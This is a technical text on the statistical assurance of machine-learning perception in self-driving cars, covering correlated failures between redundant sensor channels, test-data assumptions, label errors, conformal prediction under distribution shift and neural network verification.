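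Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, makes a similar argument about two channels, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Each channel must be able to drive the car safely on its own. Weast points out that the more common design, which merges data from all the sensors into one picture, has overlapping sensors but no independent channels. If mud covers the camera, software built to expect all three sensor types may no longer interpret the scene correctly.

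Weast measures reliability by the *mean time between failures*. If each of two channels fails once in 10⁴ hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours. A fleet of 100 cars could collect the evidence for one channel's failure rate in a few months. By Weast's figures, a human driver has an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours, so 10⁸ hours would be 2,000 times as long, though Weast writes 10,000.

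Even one failure in 10⁴ hours is a demanding target for a learned component. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports that learned classifiers for common tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs, even after developers take many of the usual precautions. At ten images a second, a channel processes 360 million images in 10⁴ hours. Most errors in single images do no harm, and Weast counts only failures that would make the car break its safety rules, but harmful runs of errors would still have to be extremely rare.

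The product of 10⁸ hours also treats each hour as a single trial. Two failures are dangerous together only if they overlap, so their duration matters. If failures in both channels begin independently at a rate λ and last for τ hours, overlaps begin at a rate of about 2λ²τ. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, failures that last a second overlap about 6 × 10⁻¹² times an hour. Failures that go unnoticed for 100 hours, such as a sensor knocked out of alignment, overlap about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is 200 times the rate implied by Weast's product, even with no common cause.

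### Missed dangers against false alarms

The voting rule determines which kind of error becomes rare. The table shows three rules for three independent subsystems. Each subsystem makes each kind of error with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| The car brakes if danger is reported by | Missed dangers per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| At least one subsystem | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At least two subsystems | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
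| All three subsystems | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

Only the majority rule makes both misses and false alarms rare, and it needs a third subsystem. With two channels, braking whenever either reports a danger makes misses rare, but the two channels' false alarms add up to one every 5,000 hours. Requiring both channels to agree makes false alarms rare but misses more common.

Weast considers missed detections the main concern, because a car that brakes unnecessarily won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. This is an assumption about the environment, and many drivers violate it every day. Betschinske and colleagues describe a stricter example in ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. This limit is cautious, since most false alarms don't end in a collision, but a two-channel car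 that brakes when either channel detects an obstacle would have to meet some limit of this kind.

### When failures share a cause

In a *common-cause failure*, several supposedly separate parts fail for one reason. For example, two detectors may both overlook a mattress on the road because neither had a mattress among its training images. Take Weast's two channels, each with a failure probability of *p* = 10⁻⁴ per hour, and suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The shared failures alone occur with a probability of

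$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

per hour. This is 100 times the 10⁻⁸ that multiplication predicts, although 99% of each channel's failures have nothing to do with the other channel.

Researchers usually measure dependence by the *correlation* ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. Let each channel have a variable that equals 1 if it fails in a given hour and 0 if it doesn't. Each variable has the mean *p* and the variance *p*(1 − *p*). By definition,

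$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both fail}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

and therefore

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 10⁻⁴ and ρ = 0.6, this is

$$10^{-8} + 0.6 \times 10^{-4} \times 0.9999 \approx 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

The second channel then prevents only 40% of the failures, instead of 99.99%. When *p* is very small, ρ is roughly the share of one channel's failures in which the other also fails, so a correlation of 0.01 has about the same effect as 1% of failures having a common cause. A correlation of 0.6 at this failure rate corresponds to a *c* of about 6,000 in the notation of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

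### How independent are separately trained networks?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of simple neural networks. Some networks recognised handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, and others sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes of animals and machines. The researchers trained pairs of networks that could differ in their training images, their structure, and how the program chose their random starting values.

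Giving the two networks different structures and starting values barely changed the correlation between their errors. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. When each learned from its own half of the images, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.65, even for pairs that also differed in structure and starting values. Each network in those pairs got about 10% of the letters wrong, so independent errors would have coincided on 1.1% of letters. With a correlation of 0.58, they coincided on about 6.5%.

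Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation between the networks' errors was only about 0.25 in the most uncertain group but close to 1 in the least uncertain group, where the few errors were nearly always shared. This suggests that shared errors do not occur mainly on illegible letters and blurred photographs. Some images in the least uncertain group may have had wrong labels, which would count as errors for any good network. Otherwise, both networks were wrong on the same images while showing little uncertainty.

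The researchers also tried to make the errors less correlated by penalising one network for repeating the other's mistakes. With a mild penalty, the correlation for letters fell to about 0.5 and the pair's combined accuracy rose by almost one percentage point. With a very strong penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Lowering the correlation doesn't reduce shared errors if accuracy falls this much. Two networks that are each wrong on 28% of letters would both be wrong on 7.8% of them even if their errors were independent, while the original pair, with a correlation of 0.71, were both wrong on only about 6.5%.

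Under the most favourable assumptions of Gottschalk and colleagues, two independent subsystems would reduce the number of test images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the subsystems, 37 billion images would still be needed.

Showing that the correlation is low enough is no easier than testing the whole system. For a system target of $p_{\text{tol}}$, each of two subsystems may fail with a probability of about $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, and the correlation has to be about as small as that. But if the true correlation is zero, the value measured in *N* samples typically differs from it by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. To get that uncertainty below $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, engineers need roughly

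$$N \approx \frac{3}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

samples, which is the size of the direct test that they wanted to avoid.

These experiments are not conclusive for cars, because the networks were small and were wrong in 10% to 34% of cases, whereas the argument concerns systems that fail at most once in 10,000 hours. The correlation of 0.6 may not carry over to such rare failures, but the near-perfect correlation among confident errors gives no reason to expect a much lower one.

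### Do different sensors help?

The networks in these pairs saw the same image, so the experiments are mainly evidence about redundancy in software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from the physics of different sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but can mistake irrelevant metal objects for obstacles, while a camera works poorly in bad weather but seldom makes that mistake. Fog, heavy rain and snow cause trouble for both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. The vote counts missed objects and false detections separately, so these errors aren't added together.

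Fog might cause ghosts in two subsystems at once, but they argue that a lidar that keeps reporting obstacles in fog makes the car drive slowly, and a sudden stop at low speed is much less dangerous.

This is a good argument against the causes it names. It would be weaker if fog also shortened the lidar's range, because camera and lidar would then miss the same distant pedestrian. Other causes are unrelated to the sensors' physics. For instance, if the same people labelled the training data for every channel and none of them marked people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, every channel could fail to recognise them. Keeping the training data separate addresses such causes, and it was the only one of the three differences that clearly lowered the correlation in the experiments. But the two training sets there were halves of one collection, so data from different places and labellers might lower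 it further.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw the same letters. All five networks were wrong about the same 3% of the digits. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 0.09%, given their individual error rates. The researchers stress that five views of a digit are a toy version of camera, radar and lidar. They expect a correlation like this to reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

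A more realistic comparison uses two real sensors on the same scene. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recordings and sorts the labelled objects into four groups: found by both, by the camera only, by the lidar only, or by neither. The correlation between the two detectors' misses can be calculated from these counts. Suppose that of 1,000 pedestrians, both detectors find 860, each finds 50 that the other misses, and neither finds the remaining 40. Each detector then misses 9%, so if the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in about 8 cases. In this example they do so in 40 cases, which gives a correlation of 0.39.

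The study also separates the objects by distance, because a distant object returns fewer laser pulses and takes up fewer pixels, though the two effects grow at different rates. Distance alone can create dependence. Suppose each detector misses 1% of nearby pedestrians and 19% of distant ones, and that the misses are independent at each distance. If half of the pedestrians are nearby, each detector misses 10% overall. The share that both miss is

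$$\frac{0.01^2 + 0.19^2}{2} = 1.81\%$$

instead of the 1% that multiplying the averages gives. Neither detector affects the other, and they may use entirely different physics. They fail together because the same pedestrians are hard for both.

### A model of dependent errors

The *beta-binomial* model extends this idea from two distances to any number of conditions. In their review of ways to shorten road tests, Betschinske and colleagues describe how Berk and colleagues used it to work out how reliable each sensor has to be when the sensors vote. The ordinary binomial model treats sensor errors as independent. In the beta-binomial model, the probability that a sensor errs varies from one situation to the next, and the sensors are independent only within a situation. The varying probability follows a *beta distribution*, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends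 on two numbers, *a* and *b*. The average error probability and the correlation between any two sensors are

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}$$

and the probability that three sensors all err is

$$\frac{a(a+1)(a+2)}{(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)}$$

The table applies the model to sensors that each fail with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The correlation values of 0.24 and 0.6 are close to those that Gottschalk and colleagues measured in very different circumstances.

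| Correlation | Two of two fail | At least two of three fail | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.24 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

If sensor failures have a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote among three sensors is hardly better than one sensor. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the chance that all three fail is 20,000 times the product of their individual failure rates, because conditions that make two sensors fail will often make the third fail too.

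The model is more realistic than multiplying the sensors' error rates, but it gives every sensor the same error rate and every pair the same correlation. It therefore can't represent a radar that keeps working in fog that blinds the camera. Users of the model also have to estimate the correlation, and for very rare failures there is again too little data.

Errors in measured values, such as an overestimated distance, need a different method. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests a *copula*, a function that combines separate error distributions into a joint one. It warns that errors become dependent when several quantities are estimated from the same data sources.

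Betschinske and colleagues accept redundancy as a reason for less testing, but only after engineers analyze whether the channels share any way of failing. This analysis requires detailed knowledge of how the system works inside. It is also hard to combine the confidence levels from separate channel tests into one for the whole car. The review covers ten approaches to reducing road testing, none of which could replace it entirely.

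### What developers now claim

Mobileye has kept the idea of separate channels. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes developing two completely separate self-driving systems and argues that this makes the car safer and brings it to market sooner. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) wrote that the question of how safe is safe enough was still unsettled, and described the mean time between failures as a key benchmark that is easy to grasp and measure.

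Mobileye's newer safety architecture adds a second test. According to the summary *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the mean time between failures must be at least as long as human drivers', and the car must not take unreasonable risks. The supplier decides which risks are unreasonable but discloses where it draws the line, which lets regulators and customers dispute it.

Matching human drivers is a much easier target than the 10⁻⁹ of 2017, and developers can test for it without assuming independence. With Weast's figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours, the 3/*n* rule requires 150,000 hours without one. For fatal accidents, at one in a million hours, it requires three million hours, or 3,000 hours for each of 1,000 cars. A car that is exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing either test, so a car has to be considerably safer to have a good chance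 of passing. The developers also have to keep the software the same throughout the test, or show that their changes haven't made it worse, and drive on roads like those where customers will use the car.

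## What must hold of the data for test results to hold in use?

Test results carry over to use under several conditions, one of which is that the test cars drive on the same kinds of roads as customers do. Suppose a detector misses 50 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test. Its measured miss rate is 0.5%, and engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 0.63%. This claim relies on five assumptions about the data, each of which supports a different step in the argument.

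| Data assumption | Step that uses it | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of case is as common in the test as in use | Taking the test's miss rate as an estimate of the rate in use | The estimate is too high or too low, however large the test |
| A miss in one case doesn't change the chance of a miss in another | Calculating the margin between 0.5% and 0.63% | The margin is usually too narrow |
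| The labels are correct | Counting the pedestrians and the misses | The count is wrong, often in the detector's favour |
| The test contains enough cases of each rare kind | Claiming that the detector also works for that kind | The claim has almost no evidence behind it |
| The test data played no part in building the detector | Treating the test cases as new to the detector | The measured rate is too low |

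### Dependent, rare and reused cases

Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians are really 1,000 people who each appear in ten images, and the detector either recognises a person in all ten or in none. The test then contains only 1,000 independent cases, with five misses. The measured rate is still 0.5%, but the 95% limit rises from 0.63% to 1.05%. More generally, if each person appears in *m* images and the misses in any two images of the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* images are worth about

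$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.6, the 10,000 images are worth about 1,560. Images of different people can also depend on one another, for instance if a team filmed all of them on the same foggy morning.

A large test can still contain too few cases of a rare kind. If 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector misses none of them, the zero-failure bound still allows a miss rate of up to 14% for wheelchair users. Such a rate would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so it would be hard to notice there. To show that the detector misses at most 0.5% of wheelchair users, the team would need to test it on about 600 of them without a miss.

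Testing on data used in training makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose half of the test pedestrians also appeared in the training images, and the detector recognises all of those. The 50 misses then all come from the 5,000 new pedestrians, so the miss rate for new pedestrians is 1% rather than 0.5%. Developers can cause this overlap by accident when they divide a video at random, because neighbouring images of the same person end up in both sets. Putting each drive entirely in one set avoids most of the overlap.

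Choosing between detectors by their test results has a similar effect. Suppose a team tests 20 versions that all have a true miss rate of 0.5%, and the results vary independently. The lowest measured rate will be about 0.37% on average, by luck. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the reported rate will be too low, even though the team didn't train on any test images. Testing the chosen version on fresh images would correct this.

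### How often each kind of case occurs

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. If engineers divide all inputs into regions, such as day and night, the overall probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_i f_i \lambda_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of inputs that fall into region *i*, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability of failure in that region. If $\lambda_i$ is the detector's miss rate, the sum is its overall miss rate. If $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the car fails to stop in time, the sum is the failure probability of the whole system.

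Suppose the detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night.

| Share of pedestrians met at night | Misses by day | Misses at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.19% | 0.05 × 2% = 0.10% | 0.29% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 0.2% = 0.14% | 0.30 × 2% = 0.60% | 0.74% |

The overall rate rises by a factor of about two and a half, although the detector has not changed. This could happen if a firm that bought the cars for daytime deliveries starts using them as night taxis.

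Engineers who recorded separate miss rates for day and night can recalculate the overall rate without a new test, but the old test may have measured the night rate imprecisely. If 5% of its 10,000 pedestrians appeared at night, the 2% night rate comes from ten misses among 500 people, and its 95% upper confidence limit is 3.4%. With 30% of pedestrians at night, a true night rate of 3.4% would make the overall rate almost 1.2%.

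The recalculation also assumes that the rate within each region stays the same. "Night" includes lit city streets and unlit country roads, so the night rate could change if use shifts from one to the other. Smaller regions reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each.

### A reliability model with very small regions

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the regions to be so small that all inputs in one region should have the same correct answer. They call these regions cells, and add evidence about *robustness*, which is how reliably the classifier keeps giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Their model has four steps:

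1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells.
2. Estimate how often each cell occurs, by spreading a little probability around every recorded input.
3. Try random inputs within each cell and count how often the classifier is wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper limit.

An ordinary test checks only the recorded images, whereas this model also checks slight variations of them.

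Dong and colleagues demonstrated the model on a classifier that sorts points in a square into classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The error rate was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by the operational profile. The second rate was higher because the mistakes clustered near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

The same classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, nearly four times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues take the low error rate across the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. Another possible reason for the low rate is that the model takes the classifier's own majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled data. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the model records no errors there. Anyone who uses the lower figure in a safety case should explain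 the gap first.

Images have far too many possible cells to check every one. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, the researchers therefore used a network to compress each image into eight numbers. They estimated the frequencies from the compressed images and tested the classifier on a random sample of cells.

The model makes seven stated assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct answers are at least a certain distance apart, and engineers can estimate this distance from existing data.
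2. The data represent the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a sufficiently small cell have the same correct answer.
4. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
5. Inputs within a cell are equally likely.
6. The cells' frequencies and error rates are independent of one another.
7. When engineers test only some of the cells, that sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

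Dong and colleagues discuss weaknesses in some of these assumptions. The second often fails, because developers usually collect balanced data so that the classifier learns every class well. A test with equal numbers of day and night pedestrians would give the detector above a miss rate of 1.1%, which is wrong for both mixes in the table. The researchers suggest reweighting the data or adding simulated cases. They consider the fourth assumption strong when the classifier performs very badly in some region, and the sixth hard to justify in practice. Their definition of the failure rate also treats successive inputs as independent, but successive images from a moving car are not independent.

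The model can still reveal a poor trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In a case study with a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the researchers trained a second detector on images altered to mislead it. This training usually improves robustness, but here the mean average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall.

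### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations need a correct count of the errors. Suppose a test contains 10,000 pedestrians, but the labellers overlooked 100 of them. The detector misses 80 of those 100 and 50 of the other 9,900. The scoring software can only count misses among labelled pedestrians, so it reports

$$\frac{50}{9{,}900} \approx 0.5\%$$

but the true miss rate is

$$\frac{50+80}{10{,}000} = 1.3\%$$

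More than half of the detector's misses are among the 1% of pedestrians who have no label, so the test doesn't count them. People and detectors tend to overlook the same pedestrians, such as those who are far away or half hidden. If the detector missed unlabelled pedestrians no more often than the others, the missing labels would hardly matter. The scoring software also counts a false alarm for each of the 20 unlabelled pedestrians that the detector did find, so a developer who tries to reduce false alarms may make the detector worse.

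If the team knows only that 1% of the pedestrians are unlabelled, the true miss rate could be from 0.5%, if the detector finds all of them, to 1.5%, if it finds none. To narrow the range, someone has to find and label a sample of these pedestrians.

In widely used datasets, far more than 1% of the labels are missing. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had four image datasets relabelled. Several people in turn marked every object they could see, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people then judged what each box contained. Experts checked samples of the images and found that the original labels omitted 11.1% of visible objects in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car. The KITTI figure includes objects in areas that the original labellers had deliberately excluded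 from scoring. The new labels still omitted 3.8% of visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI.

Many of the unlabelled objects were small. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was fairly clear reduced the number of missing labels from 57.4% to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI, but only from 8.4% to 3.6% in Cityscapes. Small objects are often distant, so these labels matter most for a fast car, which has to recognise people early.

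Software that searches for label errors still misses many of them. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate, and that its own detection method missed up to 66% of the label errors. Penquitt and colleagues also found that existing methods, which do well on artificial errors, have difficulty with real ones.

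Labels can also name the wrong class. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten common test sets of images, text and sound. Five people reviewed each flagged label selected for checking. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the test images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The true shares are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm hadn't flagged. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail in 3.3% of cases, so such a test set can't support a claim that a classifier fails only once in a thousand cases.

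Both studies found that correcting the labels mostly left the ranking of models unchanged, which is reassuring for a developer choosing between detectors. But a safety guarantee depends on the actual error rate, and Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did change the measured performance.

### Error margins from past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled cases to put an error margin around a model's output, without any assumption about how the model works. Suppose the braking car's detector estimates the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers collect 999 new images with known distances, calculate the error in each, and sort the errors by size. They take the 990th smallest as the margin. If it is 2.1 m, they can claim that in the next image the true distance will be within 2.1 m of the estimate, with a probability of at least 99%. That would meet the limit of 2.25 m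 that the car's 30 m braking rule allows, in at least 99% of images. For *n* images and a permitted failure rate of α, the margin is the error with the rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof needs the 999 old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent cases from the same distribution are exchangeable. If the cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with 99% probability. The developers must also have trained the model on other data, as *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) explains. Otherwise its errors on the 999 images would tend to be smaller than on new ones.

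The 99% guarantee holds on average over all images, so if only 1% of images show fog, the margin could fail in every one of them. It also applies to a single new image, not to ten in a row. A guarantee of 99.99% needs at least 9,999 labelled images.

### What a shift costs

Suppose that conditions in use differ from those in which the engineers collected their 999 images. The *total-variation distance d* between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event A:

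$$d = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

One such event is "the error is within the margin". If it has a probability of 99% under the old conditions, its probability under the new ones can be lower by at most *d*. The guarantee therefore becomes

$$P(\text{error within the margin}) \geq 1 - \alpha - d$$

With *d* = 0.05, the 99% guarantee becomes a 94% guarantee. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof of this kind.

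Barber and colleagues prove a more general result, which also covers cases that influence one another or drift over time. For independent cases, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of old case *i* and the new case. If every $d_i$ is 0.05, this guarantees only about 89%. The bound is weaker because the proof swaps an old case with the new one, which changes the distribution in two places. When all the old cases come from a single distribution, engineers can use the simpler bound and keep the 94%.

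Both bounds allow for the worst possible change. If night driving rises from 5% to 30% and nothing else changes, *d* is 0.25, so the bound allows the miss rate to rise by 25 percentage points. In the earlier example, the miss rate rose by only 0.45 points, from 0.29% to 0.74%. The operational profile gives a much closer estimate here because it uses separate error rates for day and night.

The bounds are least useful for very rare failures. If the permitted failure rate is one in 10,000, a *d* of 0.05 allows about 500 times that rate. Barber and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another bound that multiplies the failure rate by a factor, but it requires stronger assumptions about the shift.

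*d* is hard to know in practice. An image contains millions of values, and nobody has a formula for how likely each possible image is. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating *d* without such formulas impractical. Engineers could compare the distributions of the detector's errors instead of the images, which never gives a larger distance and often gives a much smaller one. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds that are generally tighter still, using a simpler measure of distance. But engineers can only know the errors in the new conditions if somebody measures true distances there, and with enough of those measurements they could calculate a new margin instead. They also have to make the safety claim before they know what conditions the car will meet next year.

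In one experiment, Barber and colleagues used conformal prediction to estimate how much electricity two Australian states would exchange over about two and a half years. The margins should have contained the true value 90% of the time but did so only 85.2% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the data into a random order, which makes the cases exchangeable, the figure was 89.9%. On the unshuffled data, giving recent cases more weight raised the figure from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the margins about 7% wider.

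### Shift between places and devices

The second experiment involved a shift between places. Barber and colleagues used 1,119 American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote had changed in 1,957 counties elsewhere. The margins around the predictions contained the true value in 74.3% of counties, instead of the intended 90%.

A change of device can do even more harm. Suppose developers train a program to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital, which uses a portable machine for patients too ill to leave their beds and a fixed machine for the others. The portable machine took the X-rays of 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A program that learned only to tell the two machines apart would find 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clear 90% of the other patients. At a second hospital that uses the fixed machine for everybody,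 it would find no pneumonia.

Testing on X-rays held out from training would not reveal this if they also came from the first hospital. A check for unfamiliar images would miss it too, because the program has seen many X-rays from fixed machines, and the change is in how often such an X-ray belongs to a patient with pneumonia. Reweighting the old data can't correct this, because the method that Barber and colleagues cite for such corrections requires that a given input have the same probability of each correct answer in both places.

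The developers could test the program on X-rays from hospitals that contributed no training data. For a claim about new hospitals in general, each hospital counts as one case, however many X-rays it supplies. Even if the program works well at ten randomly chosen hospitals, by the zero-failure bound it could still fail at up to 26% of all hospitals.

### Does a verified guarantee carry over?

For a system that steers by camera, engineers may have a proof that rests on measured perception errors, and want to know whether it still applies in a new place. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a method with three steps:

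1. *Abstraction*: build a confusion matrix of true states and estimates in the original conditions, and replace every frequency in it with a range that probably contains the true one.
2. *Verification*: let a program search all frequencies within these ranges for the worst combination, and calculate the probability that the system stays safe even then.
3. *Validation*: collect data in the new conditions, and calculate how likely it is that the frequencies there also lie within the ranges.

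Suppose the range for the frequency of correct estimates at one position of the car is 85% to 95%, and 88 of 100 estimates are correct in the new conditions. If every frequency seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true frequency lies within the range is about 76%. If only 70 had been correct, that probability would be almost zero.

The guarantee has two parts. The new conditions fit the ranges with confidence 1 − γ, and if they do, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Wider ranges make the new conditions more likely to fit, but they also include worse combinations of errors, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls.

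Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. In four sets of runs under the original conditions, every run succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then added a constant error to the target's estimated position. In all ten shifted conditions, the confidence was zero, and between 2.5% and 50.5% of runs succeeded.

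These were large shifts. The smallest was 2.45 units, and the vehicle only had to come within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the original conditions. The experiment therefore shows that the method detects obvious changes, but not whether it detects subtle ones.

The reported confidence is also the median over all the vehicle's possible positions, so the new conditions may fit poorly in almost half of them. The theorem applies to a stricter version that uses the worst position. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because some positions have too little data for a stable result, but an accident could happen in one of those positions. Before engineers rely on the guarantee in the new place, they also have to collect many estimates there for which the true position is known.

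## Does a proof about a model hold on the machine that runs it?

Unlike a test, *neural network verification* can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has recorded. For a classifier f, an input c and a distance ε, a program called a *verifier* tries to prove that

$$\|x-c\| \leq \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(c)$$

The network gives every class a score, and arg max picks the class with the highest one. The formula means that every input x within a distance ε of c gets the same class as c. If that class is right for every input in this region, the network's output is correct throughout it. For images, the distance is often the largest change in any pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the region contains every picture made by lightening or darkening each pixel of c by up to 0.1.

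The region doesn't have to surround a recorded input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, in which networks advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

A simple way to find such proofs is *interval bound propagation*. The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates the range of results that each layer of the network can produce. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the verifier has proved that the network will answer "pedestrian" for every image in that range. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to certify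 an image even when the network's answer could not change. A verifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true. *Complete* verifiers, which certify everything that is true, can take very long on large networks.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is useful for a car only if the distance matches real disturbances. A person would hardly notice a picture moving sideways by one pixel, but the shift can turn a black pixel at the edge of a white sign white. That changes the pixel's value by 1, when the proof permits only 0.1. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists benchmarks with more realistic regions. In one, the region contains the views from slightly different camera positions in a room. In another, a second network generates slanted versions of an image, so the proof covers only the distortions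 that the second network can produce.

Engineers usually verify small regions around images they already have, so those images also have to represent the inputs that weren't checked. If a verifier certifies 95% of the test images, that figure is a test result and depends on the same data assumptions as any other test result.

A certificate also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports a network for a physics task that classifies 71.9% of inputs correctly, while a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic certifies 82.9%. About a fifth of all inputs are certified but misclassified.

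Some verifiers, including Murray's, rely on a bound on how fast the network's output can change, known as a *Lipschitz constant*. If m is the gap between the highest score and another score, and L is the most that this gap can change per unit of distance, the class can't change to the other one within ε as long as

$$m > L\varepsilon$$

If the gap m is 2, L is 15 and ε is 0.1, the gap shrinks by at most L × ε = 1.5, so the image passes. If the true limit were 25, the gap could shrink by 2.5 and the certificate would be invalid. L therefore has to be a true upper limit, but a common method of calculating it approaches the value from below, so it can give an L that is too small.

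Verifiers are also programs and can contain bugs. To catch these bugs, the competition includes problems with known answers. In one set, every property is false, so a verifier that certifies any of them probably has a bug.

The remaining assumption is that the network calculates with exact numbers, which no ordinary computer does.

### Adding three numbers

Computers store most non-whole numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them, so 16,777,216 + 1 gets rounded back to 16,777,216. The order of addition then changes the result:

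$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0$$

$$(16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1$$

The 64-bit format gives 1 both times, but has the same problem with larger numbers.

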